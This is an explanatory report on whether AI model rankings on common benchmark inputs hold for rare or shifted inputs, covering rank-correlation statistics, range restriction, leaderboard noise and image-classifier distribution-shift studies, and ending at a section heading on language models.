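# Do capability rankings on typical inputs predict rankings on rare inputs?

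## How a ranking is made and what it can miss

A capability ranking lists AI models in order of their scores on a test. Developers publish rankings when they release a model, companies consult them before they buy one, and researchers use them to judge which methods work. Most of the test questions are ordinary: school and university subjects, common programming tasks, and everyday requests in English. In use, models also receive rarer inputs, such as questions about obscure facts, text in languages with few written sources, odd instructions, or measurements taken before a record heatwave. Every model may do worse on these, but the evidence on whether the models keep the same order varies from one field to another.

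Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, averaged ten benchmarks. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the index with 51 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 49. Suppose a law firm needs answers about the land law of a small country and picks GPT-5.2 because of its two-point lead. The choice is sound only if the order on the ten benchmarks predicts the order on questions about that country's land law. Claude Opus 4.5 could be far better at those questions with little effect on either model's total.

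A rank reversal occurs when model A beats model B on typical inputs but loses to it on rare ones, by more than sampling error. Both comparisons require some statistics.

### Benchmarks, averages and leaderboards

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, in the simplest case a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarking is older than language models. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, allow any use of the training set, and rank models on the test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. If each right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer 0, a model's average score is its share of right answers. A leaderboard is a public table that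 sorts models by average score, or by the mean of several average scores.

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, the current one, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the suite is primarily text-based and in English, and the company measures multilingual performance separately, so a model that fails in Swahili loses no points on the index. Models with very different strengths can also get the same overall score. In *AA Intelligence Index*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores behind the 26.0 of Mistral Large 4, a French model: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score.

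To test how much a higher average means, Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied three checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards covering language, images, audio, tables and time series. The checks asked whether the gap between the averages was more than negligible relative to the variation across tasks, whether the winner won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether its lead would remain if a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. On the leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, failures were most frequent among the top ten models. The failure rate hardly changed when Oh used 7 subjects instead of all 57, so adding more questions of the same sort does not fix the problem. Oh's tasks were mostly typical, so the result shows how little an average can reveal about performance on individual tasks, but not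 what happens on rare inputs.

Image recognition also gives a reason to expect rankings to carry over. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article, the order of models in that field stayed much the same from one dataset to the next, even though the scores did not. The article also reports that leaderboards combining many tasks lack this stability, and that adding weak models to some of them can change the order at the top.

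### Three meanings of "rare"

An input may be rare in training data, rare in use, or ordinary but followed by a rare outcome, as when a weather model receives ordinary measurements the day before record-breaking weather.

Rarity in training data often differs from rarity in use. A clinic may receive questions in the local language all day, although the models it could buy had little text in that language to learn from. Long passages of the King James Bible appear all over the web, but few users ask a chatbot for them. A model might fail on an input because it had little training data for it, and the failure might go unnoticed if the input is rare in use, because people who build tests tend to include what users ask for. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes scores for single professions that weight each capability by how often it appears in real tasks of that profession.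 This weighting is sensible for a buyer who wants good work on most days, but it gives almost no weight to a task that an accountant faces once a year.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose that rare inputs make up 1% of a test, and that two models have these true rates of success:

| | Common inputs (99%) | Rare inputs (1%) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 20% | 91.28% |
| Model B | 91% | 80% | 90.89% |

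Model A's total is 0.99 × 92 + 0.01 × 20 = 91.28, and model B's is 0.99 × 91 + 0.01 × 80 = 90.89. Model A ranks first by 0.39 points even though it trails by 60 points on rare inputs. Because rare inputs make up 1% of the test, that deficit lowers model A's total by only 0.6 points, less than the 0.99 points it gains from scoring one point higher on typical inputs. The order depends on the share of rare inputs: the totals are equal when it is 1 in 61, about 1.6%, and at 2% model B ranks first.

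Over 10,000 inputs in these proportions, model A makes 872 errors and model B makes 911, so model A is the better choice for anyone who minds all errors equally. But the leaderboard doesn't show that model B makes 99 more errors than model A on common inputs and 60 fewer on rare ones. Model B is the better choice if a rare error does more than 1.65 times the harm of a common one.

Reporting the score on rare questions separately should help, but that score will be imprecise because a test of 1,000 questions holds only about ten rare ones. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n questions, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With ten questions, it is about 16 points for a model that gets half right and about 13 points for a model at 20% or 80%. Model A's 60-point deficit would still stand out from errors of this size, but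 a 15-point deficit would not.

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the same limit on real models. They checked how often a small sample of questions from a large benchmark put two models in the same order as the full benchmark did. With ten random questions from MMLU, two models had to differ by 20 points on the full benchmark before the sample ordered them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 500 questions, a difference of 2 points was enough. If a large test contains only ten rare questions, a ranking based on those ten has the same limit as one based on a ten-question sample, however long the rest of the test is.

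### Kendall's tau and what a high correlation permits

To compare two rankings of many models, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and asks whether both tests put the pair in the same order. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. If D of N pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

τ = 1 − 2D/N

so that 1 means full agreement, 0 means none beyond chance, and −1 means that one list is the other upside down. Read backwards, the formula gives the share of reversed pairs as (1 − τ)/2. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 between two rankings of them means that nine or ten pairs have changed places.

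*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. The LMArena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by user votes, matched the order of 11 models on this unusual task in 60% of the 55 pairs, a Kendall's tau of 0.2. Two unrelated rankings of 11 models would give a tau at least this far from zero about four times in ten, so the result is consistent with either no relation or a moderate one.

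Many papers report a correlation between scores instead, usually Pearson's ρ, and readers tend to take 0.9 as near-perfect agreement. For normally distributed scores there is an exact conversion, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives as Greiner's relation:

τ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, Kendall's tau is about 0.71, and the two tests rank about 14% of model pairs in opposite orders. Among twenty models, that is about 27 of the 190 pairs, and the pair a buyer cares about could be one of them.

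Correlations between real benchmarks are often lower. *One Capability or Many?*, a 2026 study of academic and economic benchmarks for current models, found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 (Spearman's, which compares positions in the two lists). If the underlying scores were normally distributed, this correlation would imply that about a fifth of model pairs change order between two benchmarks. The benchmarks in the study are mostly tests that developers know well and prepare for.

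### Range restriction

The percentages above hold only if the comparison covers the whole field, from weak models to strong ones. People choosing a model usually compare only the top five or ten, and within such a group the correlation between two tests is lower, even though the models and tests are the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

The effect is familiar from university admissions. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) explains that a university checking whether its entrance exam predicts success has grades only for the applicants it admitted. Those applicants all did well in the exam, so their scores differ less, and the correlation between exam scores and grades is lower than it would be among all applicants. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an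 entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among the people it selected, and *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* repeats his warning for medical admissions tests.

Pfaffel and colleagues give a standard formula, due to the psychologist Robert Thorndike, for working back from the correlation in the selected group to the correlation in the whole population. The same formula, solved in the other direction, predicts how far a correlation will fall. Let u be the spread of scores in the selected group (their standard deviation) divided by the spread in the whole field. Then the correlation in the group is

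r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Take ρ = 0.9 and a group of leading models with 0.3 of the full spread. The correlation drops to about 0.53. Greiner's relation turns that into a tau of about 0.35, and about 32% of pairs are now in opposite orders, against 14% in the whole field. (The conversion is approximate here, because the scores of a hand-picked top group are not quite normal.)

When the correlation ρ between scores on typical and rare inputs is 0.9, predicting a model's rare score from its typical score leaves an error of about 0.44 standard deviations. The predictable differences between models are about twice that size across the whole field, but only 0.27 standard deviations within the top group, where the error is still 0.44.

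Benchmark results match the formula's prediction. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared results from dozens of benchmarks on more than 200 models in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. Two benchmarks agreed less on models adjacent in rank than on the same number of models picked at random, and the gap widened as the groups got smaller. The top three models were almost never the same on different benchmarks. Depending on which models were compared, tau between Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena) and MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. The results date from January 2024 or before, but the mechanism does not depend on the generation of models. Part of the lower agreement among closely ranked models is measurement noise, which range restriction makes more visible.

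Two papers on rare inputs may measure the same relationship but report different results because they compare different sets of models. A paper that compares forty models of all sizes may report that rankings hold, while one that compares only the six best may report that they collapse.

### Telling a reversal from noise

Two equally capable models will swap places on about half of new tests. A change in order is meaningful only if it happens more often, or by a wider margin, than expected by chance.

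Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether a ranking depends on which questions a benchmark contains. From each of five benchmarks, they selected the half of the questions that least favoured any one model family, such as Qwen or Llama, after adjusting for ability. They kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same and ranked the models again. The new rankings agreed closely with the old ones, with a tau between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed places.

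By contrast, among pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, between 30.9% and 47.1% reversed on four of the five benchmarks. Some reversals were expected because half a test is noisier than a whole one, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random halves with the same length and mix. On those four benchmarks, the random halves typically reversed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the close pairs, and the choice of questions accounted for the rest of the reversals. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected half reversed 33.8% of the close pairs and the random halves 34.7%, so noise alone could explain the reversals there.

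Noise can also enter after the models have answered. On many leaderboards, another AI model marks the answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), researchers ran the same judge repeatedly on the same material. The top model never changed, but neighbours with almost equal scores sometimes swapped places. For the noisiest judge, tau between two runs fell as low as 0.69. A test of rare inputs marked this way could therefore show a tau well below 1 even if the models' true ranking were the same on typical and rare inputs.

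The top place on a leaderboard built on human votes can also depend on very few of those votes. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The operators give each model a score θ and assume that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θi − θj)), known as the Bradley–Terry model. They choose the scores that make the recorded votes most likely and sort the models by score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 human votes from the arena, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model.

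Both votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost, once to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and once to a model ranked 45th. An upset moves the scores more than an expected result does because the formula gives it a low probability. Huang and colleagues had a stronger AI model review the two votes, and it predicted that a typical user would probably have voted differently. MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was far more robust. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes.

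The search deliberately picks the most damaging votes, so its result does not estimate how often the top place would change with fresh voters. The votes are also old. They do show that the two leaders were so nearly tied that two odd judgements could decide the order. If GPT-4-0125-preview had then lost to its rival on some set of rare requests, the loss would not have counted as a reversal, because its lead was never secure. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for publishing a confidence interval around each model's rank, which would make such ties easy to see.

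The comparison of the invented models A and B fails the same requirement, unexpectedly on the common questions. Model A's one-point lead on the 990 common questions has a standard error of about 1.25 points, so the test could not show that model A is better on common inputs. That would take some 6,000 common questions, or fewer if both models tend to miss the same ones. On the ten rare questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 18 points if their errors are independent. The 60-point gap is more than three times that, so the test would show that model A is worse on rare inputs.

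Detecting smaller gaps on rare inputs takes far more data. If two models each get about half of the rare questions right, a tester needs about 200 rare questions for a 10-point gap to be two standard errors from zero. If rare questions make up 1% of the test, the test must have about 20,000 questions, more than the 14,042 in MMLU. Researchers who study rare inputs therefore usually collect them on purpose. They have to avoid questions so hard that every model scores near zero, because the order of the models is then mostly chance.

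## Image classifiers on new images and on hidden subsets

The best evidence that rankings hold when the inputs change comes from image recognition, where researchers can train or download hundreds of models and test them all on newly collected pictures. An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "fire engine". A typical input is a picture from the same source as the training pictures. A rare input is a picture unlike most of the training data, such as a scan from an unfamiliar hospital or an animal photographed at night. Replacing one kind with the other is called a distribution shift.

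### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Many people suspected that the leading models had adapted to the quirks of those test images and would lose part of their lead on new ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, mostly from the year after collection of the original images ended, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. They ran 34 CIFAR-10 models and 67 ImageNet models on the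 old and new sets.

Every model was less accurate on the new images. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the weakest model's from 83.3% to 67.9%. On ImageNet, the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the rankings barely changed. In the full CIFAR-10 results, 25 of the 561 pairs of models switched order (Kendall's tau of 0.91), as did 39 of 2,211 pairs on ImageNet (tau of 0.96). All the pairs that switched had been within a percentage point of each other on the old test.

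Among the top four ImageNet models, five of the six pairs swapped order, but the models were nearly tied. They were two pairs of near-identical implementations, with old scores between 82.5% and 82.9% and new scores between 72.1% and 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, each new score has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the swaps are no evidence of a real change in ranking.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If the leading models had adapted to the old test images, the gain should have been less than one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could vary the difficulty by selecting images according to the share of workers who had agreed that each one showed the stated class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test for a set made of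 the images with the highest agreement, and 11.8 points lower for the set that best matched the original levels of agreement. All the images were correctly labeled. In each version, the new scores rose in a nearly straight line with the old ones.

These were ordinary photographs of ordinary objects, so the experiment shows that rankings survive a mild change in difficulty. Larger changes required other data.

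### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to satellite pictures, wildlife cameras, artificial fog and tissue slides. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to the then-new vision transformers, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data and fitted a line. The table gives the R² of some of these fits, the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data exactly.

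| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second re-made test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The re-made test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Pictures from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Household objects on rendered backgrounds | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
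| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

An R² of 0.996 corresponds to a correlation of 0.998. By Greiner's relation, about 2% of model pairs should then change order, which matches the count from the ImageNet results of Recht and colleagues. Within a top group whose scores have 0.3 times the full spread, the correlation would still be about 0.98. On the wildlife camera images, the same restriction would lower the correlation for pretrained models from 0.94 to about 0.63, and the leaders could easily change places.

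Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the CIFAR-10 line but not off it. Where such a line holds, testers can choose a model for shifted data by its accuracy on familiar data. In a related pattern, called agreement on the line, the rates at which two models give the same answer on familiar and on shifted data also follow a line. Testers can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, and researchers use it to predict accuracy on unlabelled images.

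Miller and colleagues also reported cases where the linear relationship failed. When they added random speckle (Gaussian noise) to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, R² fell to 0.44, which implies that roughly a quarter of model pairs swapped rank. In Camelyon17, models judge whether small patches of tissue slides from several hospitals contain tumour. Models that scored 95% on slides from the hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The spread remained wide after averaging each model over ten training runs, so accuracy on the familiar hospitals was almost no help in choosing among those models for the new one.

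Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a different and usually larger dataset, could also put models on a separate line. On the wildlife camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained only on wildlife pictures. Two models on different lines can change places in the ranking even if each line is straight. Training data differs far more among language models than among these image classifiers.

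### The probit scale and a single skill

The lines are straighter when both axes are on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The scale stretches the ends, so the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 61%.

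A simple account of why this scale works comes from Recht and colleagues, who offered it as an illustration and warned against taking it for the true explanation. Give each model a skill s and each picture a difficulty t, and let the model label the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation v, the model's accuracy on the whole set is

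accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v²))

Accuracy on the probit scale is therefore a linear function of skill. This also holds for a second test set with a different m and v, so plotting the probit-scale accuracies on the two sets against each other gives a straight line.

Two models with skills 1 and 2 score 76% and 92% on a test set with m = 0 and v = 1. If the average difficulty m rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 86%. Both models drop by the same distance on the probit scale, but the weaker one loses about twice as many percentage points. The same effect can make the slope steeper than 1 in plots of raw accuracy, as it was on both re-made test sets.

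In this account, changing the test set cannot reverse a ranking, because a single number describes each model and a model with a higher number does better on every picture. A ranking can reverse only if the models differ in more than this number, so that the model with lower overall accuracy does better on some pictures.

### The Gaussian account

Miller and colleagues derived the line from a model of the data that allows for different kinds of classifier. In this model, an input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 scatter around a centre μ and inputs labelled −1 around −μ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each number. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sign of the total, w·x.

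The classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ|w|, where |w| is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The probability that it is positive is therefore

accuracy = Φ(w·μ / (σ|w|))

Now let the data shift. The centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise changes from σ to γσ. Putting the new values into the formula and taking the probit of both sides gives

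Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + (β/(γσ)) · (w·Δ/|w|)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Classifiers depart from the line only because of the second term, which contains the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and one fixed beforehand is typically about 1/√d, so the two are almost perpendicular when d is large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072 and the cosine is about 0.018. If β equals γσ, a model at 84% after the shift would be off the line by only about 0.4 percentage points.

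Real networks are not linear and real shifts are not random draws, but nearest-neighbour and other non-linear methods followed the same line when Miller and colleagues simulated this setup. The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers rely on. An adversary who knows the models can choose Δ so that they no longer fall on the line, and pretraining data that contain information about the shift can lift some models above it.

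The linear relationship can also fail if the shift changes the relative amount of noise in different features. Suppose one feature has a centre of 1 and noise of 1, while another has a centre of 0.15 and noise of 0.1. A classifier using the first scores Φ(1), or 84%, and one using the second scores Φ(1.5), or 93%. Adding fresh noise of standard deviation 1 to both features reverses this ranking. The first classifier falls to 76%, while the second falls to 56% because the added noise is much larger than its feature's signal.

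Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on the speckled CIFAR-10 pictures. Ordinary speckle is equally strong in all directions, whereas natural pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers made speckle that varied in the same pattern as the pictures, which should leave the relative noise unchanged. R² rose from 0.44 with ordinary speckle to 0.93 with the matched speckle.

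### Two features, one of which changes sign

A shift does more damage when it makes a useful feature misleading. Suppose a classifier uses two features, the animal's shape and the brightness of the background, to distinguish two animals. In the training data, each feature averages +1 for one animal and −1 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, so the two features are equally informative. At a new location the shapes are the same, but the animal that used to appear against bright backgrounds now appears against dark ones, and vice versa.

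A classifier that uses only shape has w = (1, 0), and its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%, both before and after the shift. A classifier that adds the two features has w = (1, 1), and its accuracy before the shift is Φ(2/√2), or 92%. After the shift the two features cancel, so the mean of their sum is zero and the classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(0), or 50%, which is no better than chance.

Researchers call a clue like the background a spurious correlation because it predicts the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The second classifier is off the line because the shift is in a direction where it has large weights. This is hard to avoid in two dimensions, but it also happens with thousands of features whenever a shift changes a feature that many models have learned to use.

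Intermediate classifiers give the background a weight k between 0 and 1. Their probits are (1 + k)/√(1 + k²) before the shift and (1 − k)/√(1 + k²) after it. The squares of these two numbers add up to 2, so the classifiers lie on an arc of a circle, and classifiers that do better before the shift do worse after it. When the relation is regular but not straight, as it is here, accuracy is said to be "on the curve".

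An average over a mixed test set can hide this reversal. Suppose the background misleads in 10% of the new pictures and helps as before in the other 90%. The classifier that uses both features scores 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 50, or about 88%, and still beats the shape-only classifier at 84%. It keeps its lead until misleading pictures make up about 19% of the test set. Below that share, a tester who looks only at the overall score would see the usual ranking, even though the leader trails by 34 points on the misleading pictures.

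### A search for reversed subsets

Many researchers read the straight lines as a sign that harmful spurious correlations were uncommon in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, challenged that reading by looking inside the shifted test sets. Their method, OODSelect, searches such a set for a subset on which the models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from after a shift.)

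The researchers start with a large and varied collection of models, all trained on the same familiar data, and measure each model's accuracy on held-out familiar data. They also fill in a grid with one row per model and one column per shifted example, writing 1 where the model was right and 0 where it was wrong. A model's accuracy on any subset of the shifted examples is the average of its row over those columns. The researchers then search for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models' accuracies have the lowest possible Pearson correlation with their accuracies on the held-out familiar data, with both on the probit scale.

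Trying all subsets is out of the question when there are tens of thousands of examples. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, in many small steps, to minimise

correlation + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

The penalty keeps the total weight close to S, and the weights end up near 0 or 1. The search uses 60% of the models, and the choice of settings uses another 20%. The reported correlations come from the remaining 20%, which were not used to select the examples.

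One of the datasets, Terra Incognita, contains photographs of ten kinds of animal taken by automatic cameras. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 2,980 models on pictures from three camera locations and tested them on pictures from a fourth. The correlation between the models' accuracy at the familiar locations and their accuracy at the new one was 0.89 over all 6,122 test pictures, but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000, about 16% of the total. The team also trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 scans from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all the test scans, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total.

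Pearson's correlation depends on the distances between scores, so a few models with extreme accuracies can dominate it. Spearman's rank correlation is better for comparing rankings, and Salaudeen and colleagues list both in an appendix. The next table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset they count as reversed, meaning a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Whole set: Pearson | Whole set: rank | Subset, share of test | Subset: Pearson | Subset: rank |
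|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.84 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 0.90 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (objects in photographs) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 0.60 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
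| PACS (objects in sketches) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Rank correlations support Salaudeen and colleagues' findings on most of the datasets but not on all of them, although the paper concludes that the findings are unchanged. On the PACS subset and the subset from hospital 5, the models partly kept their original order even though Pearson's correlation was negative. (On a smaller subset from hospital 5, with about 10% of the slides, the rank correlation was −0.71.) On the Terra Incognita subset of 1,000 pictures that gave the much-quoted −0.77, the rank correlation was only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so the order was closer to unrelated than to reversed. The larger subset of 1,500 pictures gives better evidence of a reversal, with a rank correlation of −0.54.

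For the 55,000 X-ray scans, the paper's main figure gives a rank correlation of −0.60, but its appendix gives −0.46. The direction is clearer on a slightly smaller subset of 50,000 scans (70% of the test set), where the correlation was −0.87, compared with 0.84 on the whole set. If scores were normally distributed, about 82% of model pairs would have kept their familiar order on the whole set, but only about 16% on the subset.

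### Could the search have manufactured the result?

The size of a subset on which a weaker model beats a better one proves very little by itself, because anyone who searches a large test set for such examples will find some. Suppose that model A is right on 90% of a test and model B on 80%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of the examples, only A on 18%, only B on 8%, and neither on 2%. If we remove the 18% that only A gets right, B beats A by 98% to 88% on the remaining 82% of the test, although nothing about the examples themselves favours B.

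The main answer to this objection is that Salaudeen and colleagues selected the X-rays with one group of models and found the reversal in several hundred others. If the errors in the example were independent accidents, the discarded 18% would be an arbitrary set of examples for any new pair of models, and the better new model would still be more accurate on the remaining examples. Separately trained models therefore share whatever makes the selected scans hard for accurate models.

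A random split can put versions of the same network design among both the models used to select the examples and the test models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each family of designs confined to one group. The correlations weakened but kept their direction, so part of the original effect was specific to families of networks.

They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing a subset. Random subsets of the same size kept the whole set's ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.89 for 1,000 Terra Incognita pictures and 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so small samples alone do not break the correlation. Choosing the pictures farthest from the training data, as measured by a separate image model, also did not produce the negative correlations.

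The other control used the examples that the most models got wrong. If OODSelect were only collecting mislabelled or impossible pictures, this subset should show a similar correlation. On Terra Incognita, the 1,000 most-missed pictures had a correlation of −0.24 and a rank correlation of −0.12, both within about one standard error of zero. On very small subsets of this kind, the correlation was often exactly zero because of a floor effect.

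The results of this control are less clear than those of the random one. The 7,500 most-missed X-rays had a correlation of −0.44. The 2,500 most-missed tissue slides from hospital 5 had a rank correlation of −0.74, a stronger reversal than OODSelect found at that size. If the better models all miss the same examples, those examples will be among the most-missed. Difficulty and reversal overlap in some datasets, so the control separates them well only in others.

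The subsets' contents give some further support. In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcat pictures include partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the pictures left out resemble the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight. Among the X-rays, the share of scans without any abnormality was nearly the same in the subset (39%) as in the whole set (38%), so a change in the mix of answers does not explain the reversal. The label "Pleural Other", which covers less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole set. That difference looks small because the subset makes up most of the set, but the share among the scans left out works out to about 38%.

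Patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices such as tubes also differed significantly. None of these differences establishes the cause. For the natural pictures, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe what distinguished the subsets, which produced phrases such as "frost" and "motion blur", but they judged the descriptions inconsistent. The statistical evidence that the models share a weakness is much stronger than the evidence about what it is.

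Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text on a broad range of subjects, without training them on these datasets. On the subsets where the rankings of the specially trained models reversed, the correlation between the vision-language models' two accuracies remained positive, at 0.84 on Terra Incognita and 0.94 on the X-rays. This fits the two-feature account, because a model that never trained on the three familiar cameras had no opportunity to learn the shortcuts specific to them. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against calling the vision-language models robust, because both sets of pictures may be equally unfamiliar to them, or they may have seen both during training.

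### From existence to frequency

OODSelect shows that reversed subsets exist, but it does not measure how often a user will meet one, because it searches for the least favourable subset of a given size. The ranking would hold at a hospital whose patients resembled a random sample of the test scans, since it held on random subsets. The reversal would matter to a user whose inputs come mostly from the reversed subset, perhaps a clinic that specialises in disorders of the lining of the lungs or a park whose cameras work at night.

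A subset can contain 77% of a test and have the reversed order without changing the order on the whole test. This is possible because a correlation measures the direction and tightness of a relation, not its size in percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model scores 5 points lower than a weak one on 77% of the scans and 20 points higher on the other 23%. The strong model then scores 0.23 × 20 − 0.77 × 5 = 0.75 points higher on the whole test, because its large gains on a minority of scans outweigh its small losses on the majority. A user whose scans all come from the majority would be better off with the weak model, but only by 5 points.

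The harm from a reversal therefore depends on how much of the user's data falls in the subset and how many points separate the models there. For the chest X-rays, the subset could make up a large share of the user's data, and the correlation does not show how far apart the models are on it. In the two-feature example, the models were 34 points apart on the misleading pictures, but the average could hide that gap only if those pictures were a small minority.

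A user also cannot tell in advance which inputs belong to a subset that OODSelect found, because the method needs the right answer for every example and the responses of hundreds of models, and it outputs only a list of particular pictures. To estimate how often the ranking changes, a tester would have to define a group without looking at the models' answers, such as all infrared photographs or all patients with a support device, collect enough examples of it, and compare the ranking there with the ranking on the whole set. A tester could use the lists that Salaudeen and colleagues released to choose which groups to try first.

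## Language models before and after equal preparation

Unlike most of the image classifiers, language models are rarely trained on the same data. Each developer assembles its own mix of web text, code and exercises, and many keep the mix secret. The models' rankings differ even from one ordinary benchmark to another. To show that rare inputs (here, inputs with few similar examples in the training data) change the ranking, researchers have to find more disagreement than already exists between ordinary benchmarks.

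Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. If scores are normally distributed, about 23% of model pairs would change order from one benchmark to another at that correlation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, so agreement may be much lower among models released within a few months of each other.

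### Fine-tuning every model before the test

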